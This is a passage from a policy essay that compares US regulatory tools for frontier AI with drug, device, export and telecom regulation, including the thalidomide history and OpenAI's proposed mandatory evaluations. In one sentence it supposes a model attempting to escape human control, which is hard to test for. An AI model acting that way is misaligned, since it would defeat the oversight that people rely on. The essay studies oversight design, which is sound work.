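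The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release would be most valuable for these models. The exclusion may have a practical reason, since much of the competition in open models comes from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer, and American open developers would bear the burden alone. Yet some of those American developers fear being excluded, because customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

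The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government has created a secret regulatory regime under unknown legal authorities. The government's reply on October 30 did little to answer these allegations. It identified 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31.

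The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies to properly classified records. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document later or the remark was imprecise. The government also withheld the only record it identified on the program's legal authority, a draft executive order dated nine days before the president signed Executive Order 14409.

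The index also partly shows how officials choose trusted partners. It lists 28 messages to AI laboratories, nearly all of them emails, that identify partners cleared for early access to a model. The government says the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials clear the names. The earliest message is from June 25, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework.

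Secrecy has some justification here. If the government published the exact capability threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and a list of partners would show attackers whose computers hold an unreleased model. These reasons don't apply to basic procedures, such as how a company applies or how long an answer takes. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not determine, including who had access to the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

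The order promised "use" and "nondisclosure" requirements for the government's access, but left open whether these would prevent testers from passing their findings to agencies with compulsory powers. If they do, a developer can volunteer a worrying model without much legal risk. Otherwise, it may be giving an agency the evidence to issue an order against it. Stronger protection would probably bring more models in for testing, but it would also leave the government less able to act on what it found.

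### The accord of September 2026

On September 29 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Later coverage names SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list.

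Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The September text set no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline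 for finishing their work.

Under the accord, unlike in voluntary testing, no government official examines a model. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the accord does not require anyone to send the results to the government. It could still uncover problems that a 30-day test would miss, because it covers training and internal controls as well as the finished product. How much it achieves will depend on the minimum standards, which each company sets for itself.

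It creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that abandoned its commitments would mainly risk embarrassment, although consumer-protection law might apply if the company falsely told customers that it had hired an auditor.

### Consultation

Officials can use consultation to tell a company what they think of a model it has shared with the government. Consultation and testing can each happen without the other. Two American agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), have long advised companies whose products they can later block.

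The FDA meets with companies developing new drugs, called sponsors, at several points before they apply for approval. One common meeting takes place after the mid-sized trials and before the large, expensive ones. The sponsor sends its questions and data in advance, and FDA staff explain what evidence they expect. This helps the sponsor avoid spending several years on a trial that would not persuade the agency, and it gives the agency a better application. But under FDA regulations, what employees say informally is their best judgment at the time and does not bind the agency.

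A sponsor that wants more certainty can request a special protocol assessment. It submits the protocol, or detailed plan, for a trial it intends to rely on for approval, and the FDA aims to respond within 45 days. If they agree on the trial's design and size, the drug statute requires a written agreement. Once the trial begins, the FDA can change the agreement only with the sponsor's written consent, or if the director of the reviewing division finds that a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has since emerged.

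Even this binds the FDA only on the design of the trial. The agency can still refuse approval if the results are poor. In 2013 it also used the exception for new science to rescind an agreement with Amarin about a trial of its heart drug Vascepa. The trial had succeeded in showing that the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, but trials of other drugs had meanwhile cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks.

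An exporter can ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify a product by identifying the entry on the export-control list that covers it. The exporter can also ask for an advisory opinion on whether a particular transaction needs a license and whether BIS would be likely to grant one. Under the regulations, a favorable opinion does not oblige BIS to issue the license later. A classification is firmer, but it only applies the current list to the product as the exporter described it. BIS can amend the list, and it can send an is-informed letter telling one company that it now needs a license for something that did not need one before.

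| Form of advice | Question | Target for a response | Can the agency depart from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FDA meeting** | What evidence will the agency expect? | Usually 30 to 75 days to hold the meeting | Yes |
| **Special protocol assessment** | Is this trial's design adequate? | 45 days | Only with the sponsor's written consent or for a substantial new scientific issue |
| **BIS classification** | Which control-list entry covers this item? | 14 days | It applies current rules, which BIS can change |
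| **BIS advisory opinion** | Is a license necessary, or likely? | 30 days | Yes |

CAISI's tests do not fit easily into this table because they are technical assessments of what a model can do. A developer may infer from an uneventful meeting afterward that the government is satisfied, but the developer has not received a legal opinion.

### When a firm may rely on official advice

A lack of objection during voluntary testing does not guarantee that the government won't restrict a model later. Anthropic stated that officials had tested its model and raised no bar to its release, but the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Many people would consider this unfair because the government had a chance to object before the launch and acted only afterward.

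The law gives such a company little help. Between private parties, the doctrine of estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person reasonably relied on, but courts rarely apply it against the federal government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurer's local representatives had led Idaho farmers to believe that their reseeded wheat was insurable, although a published regulation excluded it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover for the reseeded wheat, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent is acting beyond their authority.

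The Court also rejected an estoppel claim against the government in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). A retired Navy welder had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and a Navy employee gave him outdated information. He followed it and lost six months of benefits. The Court observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. It declined to say that estoppel could never succeed, so a developer could still try the argument.

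This rule is harsh on people who ask honest questions, but it has a democratic justification. If any employee's mistaken assurance could bind the government, that employee could in effect change a law that Congress had passed. Officials would also have good reason to stop giving advice, which would hurt companies that find it useful.

Anthropic's position was weaker than the farmers' in one respect, because the farmers had received an assurance, whereas "no bar" means only that there was no objection. The officials who test a model may also lack authority over exports. CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, but CAISI's evaluators cannot decide who needs an export license or promise that no license will be required.

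Due process can protect a defendant from punishment for past conduct if officials misled it about what the law prohibited. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company prosecuted for polluting a river should have had the chance to show that an agency's longstanding regulations had misled it. A developer that released a model on clear written advice that it needed no license would have a similar defense if prosecutors later charged it over that release, but the defense would not let it keep exporting after BIS had told it to stop.

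An agency that changes an established policy must consider how people have relied on it, as the Supreme Court held in 2020 when it set aside the first Trump administration's attempt to end the DACA program for immigrants who had arrived as children. The agency must explain its decision, but it doesn't have to keep the old policy. This rule would help a developer most if the government had publicly adopted a practice of clearing models. A private conversation with testers would carry much less weight, and an unpublished framework makes it hard to prove what the policy was.

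The safest advice is therefore given in writing by an official with authority over the question, based on a full and accurate account of the facts, and made binding by statute. A special protocol assessment meets all these conditions. Congress could create a similar process for AI, in which an agency would agree beforehand that a specified set of tests was adequate to assess a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The developer would gain certainty, and the agency could influence the tests while they could still be changed.

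The agreed tests could go out of date. A drug's chemical composition stays the same throughout a trial, but developers keep changing a model during training, and it may acquire abilities that the tests do not measure. An AI version would therefore need an exception for new evidence at least as broad as the drug statute's, which would reduce the certainty that the agreement gives developers. A protocol agreement is valuable to a drug sponsor because the FDA must eventually approve or refuse the drug, and the agreement binds that decision. Without a similar decision on the release of AI models, an agreement about tests would protect a developer only if Congress also limited the other powers that agencies could use against the same model.

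## Review and preclearance: what happens if the government does not answer

Under both review and preclearance, a developer must wait for the agency, but only under review can it go ahead if the agency misses its deadline. US drug law is useful for comparing the two because Congress kept new drugs under review for 24 years and then switched to preclearance.

### The 60-day rule of 1938

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the product's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Congress responded the next year by passing the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

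As originally passed, Section 505 of the Act (US Congress, 1938) barred anyone from selling a new drug across state lines without an effective application. The company had to submit full reports of its safety tests. The application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the government refused it or postponed that date in writing, to no later than the 180th day. *Certified Safe* describes the FDA as having only 60 days, which leaves out the possible extension.

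This default favored the company, but the company still bore the burden of proof. Under the Act, the government had to refuse an application if the company's tests were inadequate, if the results did not show that the drug was safe, or if it lacked the information to judge. Missing evidence of safety was enough to refuse a drug, provided that the agency acted in time and offered the company a hearing. Some popular accounts, such as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, wrongly state that an FDA reviewer needed proof of danger. A legislature can let applications take effect when the government does not answer and still place the burden of proof on the company, as this Act did.

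### How Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency on August 1. Her supervisors expected an easy case. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that only seven full-time and four part-time employees reviewed all the country's new-drug applications.

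Kelsey worked with a chemist and a pharmacologist, and all three found gaps in the evidence. Thalidomide looked safe in animals, but the pharmacologist questioned how well the animals had absorbed it. The human evidence was weaker. In recollections that the FDA published, Kelsey described most of the thirty or so reports from doctors as testimonials rather than scientific studies. She did not yet have evidence that the drug was dangerous.

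The FDA could stop the 60-day period from running out by telling a company that its application was incomplete and listing the deficiencies. The company then had to resubmit, which started a new 60-day period. Kelsey remembered that staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day of every application, because everyone feared that somebody would miss the deadline. She understood that somebody once had.

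Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety, including in pregnancy, since a drug that damaged adults' nerves within months might harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy, and it offered a warning label rather than a new study. On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide, which doctors had begun to link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its own application the following March.

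Under the 60-day rule, this outcome depended on reviewers meeting every deadline. Merrell had hoped to be selling the drug by Christmas 1960, and could have done so if the first letter had gone out late. The warning from Germany came about a year after that.

The 1938 Act also exempted drugs that qualified experts were investigating, a gap that no review deadline could close. Merrell used the exemption to distribute thalidomide widely, so some pregnant women received the drug from their doctors even though Kelsey had kept it out of pharmacies. The company had named thirty or forty investigators to the FDA, but the full list, which the agency obtained only after Merrell withdrew its application, had more than 1,000 doctors. Merrell had told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA associated ten American cases of phocomelia, a severe malformation of the limbs, with these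 supplies and at least seven more with thalidomide from overseas.

### Approval and proof of effectiveness

Congress reversed the default in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which required a company to get approval instead of letting its application take effect by itself. The amendments gave the FDA 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. If the agency does neither in that time, it has broken the law, but the drug stays off the market. The company can sue over the delay, but a court would normally order the agency to make a decision, not to approve the drug.

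The amendments also required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Thalidomide had little to do with this requirement, since the drug did help people sleep. Congress used the alarm over thalidomide's safety to address drug effectiveness as well, which matters for anyone trying to measure the drawbacks of the switch to preclearance.

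In 1962, Congress also let the FDA demand the results of animal tests before a company tried a drug on people, and let it require investigators to promise not to pass supplies of the drug to others. Congress made approvals easier to withdraw as well. Under the 1938 Act, the government could suspend a drug on safety grounds only if it found that new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe. After 1962, it could also withdraw an approval if new evidence meant that the drug was no longer shown to be safe. In an emergency, the responsible cabinet secretary could suspend an approval immediately. Drug approval therefore begins as preclearance and then works as a license, which the government can suspend or withdraw.

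### Thirty days before a human trial

Congress and the FDA kept the older default for an earlier stage, when a company wants to test an unapproved drug in people. The company must first file an investigational new drug application, or IND. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold or lets the trial start sooner. FindLaw's copy of the rule, last updated in January 2025, forbids investigators to give the drug to anyone before the IND takes effect. After that, the company may ship the drug for the trial without the approval it would need for sale, according to eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*.

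A clinical hold is an order that stops a proposed trial from starting or a current one from continuing. The FDA can impose one if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable risk, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. A hold turns review into preclearance, because the company must then wait for the agency's permission and can no longer proceed if the agency does not answer.

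Companies have disliked how quickly the FDA can put a trial on hold. When the FDA rewrote the rules in 1987, one commenter accepted immediate holds where patients' safety or rights were at stake, but wanted every other hold to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA answered that its procedures had to suit a system that gives reviewers little time. That answer is persuasive, because if the FDA's silence lets a trial begin on day 31, an objection that takes effect only after months of appeals would come too late to protect patients.

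It makes sense to let a drug trial begin if the agency does not answer, but to require explicit approval before a drug goes on sale. An early trial usually exposes a few dozen people who have agreed to take part under medical supervision, and the company can stop it within a day. It also produces evidence the agency will need later. A drug on general sale may reach millions of people before anyone notices a rare side effect. The case for letting a trial begin by default is weaker if the "trial" involves more than 1,000 doctors and few records, as with thalidomide.

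### The notification that is not one

Medical devices show that an instrument's name can be a poor guide to its default rule. A company that wants to sell a moderate-risk device usually has to file a "premarket notification", known as a 510(k) after the section of the statute that requires it. Despite its name, this filing is preclearance because, as the FDA explains, the company may not market the device until it receives an order declaring it "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale.

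The Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA action on a premarket notification* lists what the agency can do with a submission. It can find the device equivalent or not equivalent, ask for more information, withhold its decision until it receives a missing disclosure statement, or tell the company that it did not need to file. No provision lets the company start selling if the agency does not respond. The term "notification" was more accurate under the original 1976 law, which required 90 days' notice, after which a company that had heard nothing could begin to sell. In 1990, Congress made an FDA order compulsory before sale.

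The FDA usually decides within about 90 days, but an incomplete submission can take much longer. According to FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*, the agency considers a submission withdrawn if it fails the initial check and the company does not correct it within 180 days. If the FDA does not answer, the company has to keep waiting.

The standard is easier to meet than the one for drugs. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a new type of device falls automatically into the highest-risk class and needs full premarket approval or reclassification, unless it is equivalent to an existing one. Many companies can therefore compare their device with an older one instead of running a clinical trial, which saves a great deal of work when a product changes only slightly. But the older device may have reached the market by comparison with a still older one, and small differences can add up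 over several generations. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, reached American patients by this route, and the company recalled it in 2010 after many implants failed early.

### What delay costs, and what haste costs

The best-known estimate of the 1962 law's costs and benefits is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient not sold before. Companies introduced an average of more than 40 a year in the decade or so before the law and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using a statistical model, based on the earlier years, that predicted introductions from the size of the drug market, Peltzman estimated that the old rate would have continued without the law. He also estimated that patients lost more from having fewer good drugs than they gained from avoiding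 ineffective ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

Critics, including the economists Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins in a 1975 comment, soon disputed Peltzman's method. Introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so a model fitted to the boom years may overestimate how many would have followed. Counting introductions also gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Peltzman inferred a drug's value from how demand for it changed as doctors gained experience, but a doctor who treats a few dozen patients often cannot tell whether the drug works.

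Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) dealt with some of these objections by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter in those years. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something besides American law was evidently making new drugs harder to find, but the law probably made the decline there worse.

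Peltzman's estimate, even if right, combines the cost of changing the default with the cost of proving effectiveness, because the 1962 amendments required approval and proof of effectiveness at the same time. Trials that prove effectiveness are slow and expensive, and Congress could have required approval for safety alone. An AI law aimed at catastrophic risk would probably do that, since nobody proposes to make developers prove that a chatbot is useful. It would therefore avoid much of the expense that Peltzman attributed to the amendments. However, delay could matter more for AI models than for drugs. A 180-day wait is short compared with the years a drug stays on sale, but it could be a large part of the time before a better model replaces a new one.

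Rushed reviews also cause problems. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions, at first twelve months for ordinary drugs and six for priority ones. Missing a target does not approve the drug, but it embarrasses the agency and could endanger its funding. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals had bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared how drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline and drugs approved at other times fared on the market.

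The drugs approved just before a deadline did worse. Their odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and their odds of receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious, were 4.4 times as high. These figures are very uncertain because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the withdrawal figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data and maintained their main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The original ratios are therefore best read as a sign of a problem whose size is uncertain. The drugs approved at the last minute may also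 have been harder cases from the start, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference.

The FDA was operating under preclearance, so it could have let the deadlines pass without putting any drug on the market. If the effect is real, officials hurried anyway. Reformers who change the default to "no" would therefore prevent a forgotten product from reaching the market, but officials may still feel pressure to say yes.

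### From 90 days to 30

Executive Order 14409 also has a 30-day window, but only the length matches the rule for human trials. The FDA can use its 30 days to stop a trial, whereas under the order developers give access voluntarily and officials have no power to object when the window ends.

That was also true of the longer window in the draft. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the text that President Trump had been due to sign on May 21, 2026, which allowed up to 90 days where the order now allows 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump postponed the signing and said the order "could have been a blocker".

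In the final text, the White House therefore shortened the window but gave up no legal power, since the draft had not included a veto either. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) implies that the White House added the disclaimer of mandatory licensing when it cut the window, but the draft already contained that disclaimer word for word.

The government lost up to 60 days in which to learn about a model. The Congressional Research Service warns that the 30-day window may be too short to identify potential risks. The time needed depends on the test. Testers can run a set of automated hacking puzzles in hours or days. To find out whether a model helps beginners carry out difficult laboratory work, they have to recruit volunteers, give the model to only some of them and watch both groups for weeks. The window therefore suits testing for cyber risks, the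 order's main focus, better than testing for biological risks.

The White House argued that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This is an argument against a broad, compulsory scheme. It has less force against giving testers more time with the few models that qualify, as long as developers can still decline.

### A mandatory evaluation that cannot block release

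On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI made a proposal that would be stricter in one respect. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls on Congress to require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the center has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would assess a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

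Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's rules amount to compulsory testing with a waiting period. They fall short of a review because the government has no power to object. They are also weaker than the 1938 drug law, which also let a product go ahead if the government did not answer, but allowed the FDA to postpone the date or refuse the application. Under OpenAI's rules, Kelsey could have published her doubts about thalidomide but could not have stopped Merrell from selling it.

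Khan (2026) makes the strongest criticism in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on the OpenAI proposal of the same name. Khan argues that the scheme "binds least when capacity is thinnest". CAISI would be most likely to miss a deadline when several developers finished new models at once, which may also be when competition tempts them to cut corners. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for the center. Khan expects this to be tight, more because of competition for experts than because of computing costs.

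Automatic permission also gives a developer a reason to submit poor documentation and answer questions late until the deadline passes. The FDA handled this under the 1938 Act by declaring applications incomplete, and Congress could similarly start CAISI's review period only when a submission is complete. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which the 1938 Act also had, with a limit of 180 days. A fixed limit would give an overloaded agency more time without letting it hold a model back indefinitely.

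OpenAI's design has a serious rationale. A missed deadline is a sign that an agency is busy and is not evidence that a model is dangerous. If silence counted as a refusal, Congress could halt frontier model releases by underfunding CAISI, and officials who disliked a company could harm it by doing nothing. Inaction is also harder to challenge in court than a written refusal. Khan acknowledges that preventing a single government censor from standing between a company and the public is a legitimate aim.

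Publishing CAISI's findings would also put some pressure on developers. A developer that released a model after CAISI had publicly found it dangerous would alarm its customers and insurers, and anyone the model later harmed would have useful evidence for a lawsuit. But these pressures work best against harms that a company could pay for. As Khan points out, liability after a biological attack or a loss of control does not undo the event. Publication also would not warn the public in advance if the developer could wait until release to post the findings.

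Anthropic published a competing plan eight days later. According to Khan, it would create a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. Both companies think testing should be compulsory, but they disagree about what should happen after a failed test.

| | Waiting period | If the agency is silent | Can the agency stop the product? | Instrument |
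|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New drug, 1938 law** | 60 days, extendable to 180 | Sale may begin | Yes | Review |
| **New drug, 1962 law** | 180 days, longer by agreement | No sale | Yes | Preclearance, then a license |
| **Human trial of a new drug** | 30 days | Trial may begin | Yes, by a clinical hold | Review |
| **510(k) device** | Usually about 90 days | No sale | Yes | Preclearance |
| **Executive Order 14409** | Up to 30 days, by consent | Release may proceed | No | Voluntary testing |
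| **OpenAI's proposal** | A deadline that Congress would set | Release may proceed | No | Compulsory testing |

### How far drug approval transfers to AI

*Certified Safe* makes the fullest case that AI could have an approval system, although it draws mainly on aircraft certification. Under its scheme, a developer would need permission before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and could deploy the model only if it met every requirement. *Certified Safe* argues that this fits the way companies already build models and would correct an imbalance of information, because developers know far more about their products than the government or the public does.

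The history of drug regulation supports the point about information. Before 1962, companies could send the FDA testimonials because they were not required to provide better evidence. Kelsey recalled being shocked by how poor some of the work was, and partly credited the new law for the improvement that followed. A company that cannot sell its product without good evidence has a strong reason to pay for it. On this view, regulators should not wait for a mature science of AI testing before requiring approval, because the requirement would help to create that science.

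Medical researchers had been running randomized trials since the 1940s, so when Congress demanded "well-controlled investigations" in 1962, experts knew roughly what that meant. No equivalent method exists for showing that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still at an early stage, so they recommend that regulators begin with broad principles and close oversight, and move toward specific rules later. *Certified Safe* itself includes the lack of a complete list of requirements, and of reliable experiments to test them, among its major challenges.

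Researchers can study some parts of the problem with a controlled trial, such as by comparing beginners who have a model's help with beginners who don't. They cannot do the same for a model's attempt to escape human control, which might happen once in a million uses and only under conditions that no tester thought to create. Thalidomide similarly passed the usual animal tests, but the danger lay in a group of patients whom Merrell had hardly studied.

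Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist and historian of the FDA who led the study of deadlines, examines the analogy with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They conclude that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically. They point out that the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, the risks may spread from one place to another, and many different parties build and adapt a system. They do not rule approval out, and expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could overcome some of these difficulties.

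A frontier model is hard to define as a product partly because it has no single purpose. The FDA judges whether a drug is safe under the conditions of use on its label. A frontier model has no comparable label, since the same model may write poetry, diagnose a patient and search for flaws in a bank's software. Doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for purposes the FDA never assessed, but the patient still has to go through a doctor and a pharmacist. A regulator could try to create a similar control for AI by approving a model only for certain customers or only with certain safeguards. This would work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

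Updates create a further problem because developers revise released models every few months and sometimes change the safeguards or surrounding software in between. Requiring a new approval for every revision might lead developers to put off improvements, including improvements to safety, but if no revision needed one, the approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use. OpenAI proposes thresholds that determine when a new version needs another evaluation. A regulator could also compare each new version with the last one approved, as in a 510(k) for medical devices, though it would need to return to a fixed baseline now and then to stop small increases in capability from accumulating. A third option comes from a 2022 law that lets the FDA authorize a plan for future changes along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

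Drug law also suggests that Congress could set different defaults for different stages of release. A developer could offer a new model to a limited number of trusted partners after a 30-day review in which the agency's silence counted as approval, but would need affirmative approval before releasing it to everyone. The first stage would produce evidence for the second, as clinical trials do. The law would have to limit how many partners could receive the model and require them to keep records and report problems. Otherwise a developer could put its model into wide use while the agency was still studying the application, as Merrell did with its drug.

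## Licensing: permission with continuing conditions

Under preclearance, an agency decides once. If it approves a model in March and users discover in June that the model can help design a toxin, the approval by itself gives the agency no way to respond. A license lets the agency respond because the permission continues after release and depends on how the holder behaves.

### What continues after the grant

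Licensing mainly adds continuing conditions. An agency might license a model on condition that the developer secures the weights to a stated level and reports incidents within a day. A developer that broke a condition could lose the right to sell the model, which for a leading company would cost far more than the fine of up to $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

Many licenses carry a right of inspection so that someone can check whether the holder is meeting the conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. An inspector overseeing an AI developer could similarly read its internal test results and access logs instead of waiting for a report.

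A license can also expire; television stations, for example, have to renew theirs every eight years. At renewal, the holder must show that it still qualifies, and the agency can update the conditions without first proving wrongdoing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, however, a license for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides, as long as the holder applied for renewal in time. An understaffed agency therefore blocks newcomers, who can't start until it approves them, while existing licensees keep operating.

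Suspension stops the activity temporarily, and revocation ends the permission. Both are harder to use on AI than they seem. If thousands of hospitals and banks have built software on a model, switching it off would hurt them too, so officials would hesitate to do it. An agency would therefore also need milder options, such as ordering the developer to disable one capability.

### Firms, models, training and release

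A legislature has to decide whether to license firms or products. A license for a firm works like a bank's charter. Officials would examine the company's security and safety staff, and a licensed developer could release new models without asking about each one. This suits a product that changes every few weeks, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. A license for a product covers one model, so officials can look closely at what it does, but they have to decide which updates make it a new product.

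When to require a license is a separate choice. A *development* license would apply before a large training run, as *Certified Safe* proposes. Only this kind could stop a dangerous model from being created, but officials would have to decide before there was a model to test. Officials deciding on a *deployment* license would have much better evidence, but unless the license also covers internal use, the developer may already be using the model internally by then.

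US telecom law licenses companies and products separately. A carrier needs permission to offer international service, and a phone that connects to its network needs its own permission.

### Declaring and certifying radio equipment

Electronic devices give off radio energy, and too much of it disrupts other people's signals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore sets emission limits and, for most devices, requires suppliers to show before sale that the device meets them. The method for showing this depends on how much interference the device could cause.

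A computer monitor emits radio energy only as a by-product. Its supplier can test the monitor, issue a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity and start selling. The supplier must keep the test records and name a responsible party in the United States. It files nothing with the FCC, but the FCC can later ask for the records or a sample.

A smartphone is designed to transmit radio signals, so it needs certification. An accredited laboratory tests the phone, and the maker applies to a telecommunication certification body, a private organization that the FCC has recognized for this work. Nobody may sell the phone until that body issues a certificate. The certification body must later retest a sample of the products it has certified, and the FCC can revoke a certificate.

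The frameworks and transparency reports that state AI laws require resemble a supplier's declaration, except that an AI developer chooses its own thresholds, whereas the monitor's supplier has to meet the FCC's limits.

Private certification works for radios largely because the limits are numerical. Two competent laboratories should get nearly the same reading from the same phone, so retesting can reveal that a certification body is approving phones that exceed the limits. Nobody can yet measure an AI model's catastrophic risk as consistently.

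This technical system is now also used to protect national security. Under a 2021 law, the FCC stopped authorizing new telecom equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, regardless of the equipment's radio emissions. In 2025 the FCC also moved to exclude laboratories and certification bodies that foreign adversaries control.

### Section 214 and Team Telecom

Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 covers carriers, the companies that transmit calls and data for the public. A carrier may not build or operate a line until the FCC certifies that the "public convenience and necessity" require it. The FCC can attach conditions to the certificate.

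The FCC has made most of this routine. Since 1999 it has given domestic carriers blanket permission. A company that wants to offer international service must still apply, but the FCC grants ordinary applications 14 days after announcing them. If foreign investors own a tenth or more of the applicant, the FCC generally refers the application to a group of security agencies known as Team Telecom.

For years this group was informal and had no deadlines. China Mobile's American subsidiary applied for an authorization in 2011. The agencies recommended refusal in 2018, and the FCC refused the following year. In April 2020 President Trump formalized the group by executive order, with the attorney general as chair and the secretaries of defense and homeland security as members.

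The order allows 120 days for an initial review and another 90 if the agencies find a risk that their standard measures can't contain. The first period starts only when the chair decides that the applicant has fully answered the agencies' questions, so the process can take much longer than 210 days. The group then recommends that the FCC grant the application, grant it with conditions or refuse it. If the group misses its deadline, the application is not automatically approved, and the FCC still has to decide.

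If the agencies think they can manage the risk, they negotiate a mitigation agreement with the company. The company might promise to keep American customers' records in the United States, restrict foreign employees' access to its network and allow inspections. The FCC then makes compliance a condition of the authorization, so a company that breaks a promise to the security agencies can lose its right to operate. CAISI's testing agreements are not tied to a license, so a developer can withdraw from one without losing any permission.

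### Revoking China Telecom's authorization

China Telecom (Americas), the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, had held section 214 authorizations since the early 2000s. In 2007 it made five commitments in a letter to the security agencies. In April 2020 those agencies recommended revoking the authorizations, partly because the company had misstated where it stored its American records.

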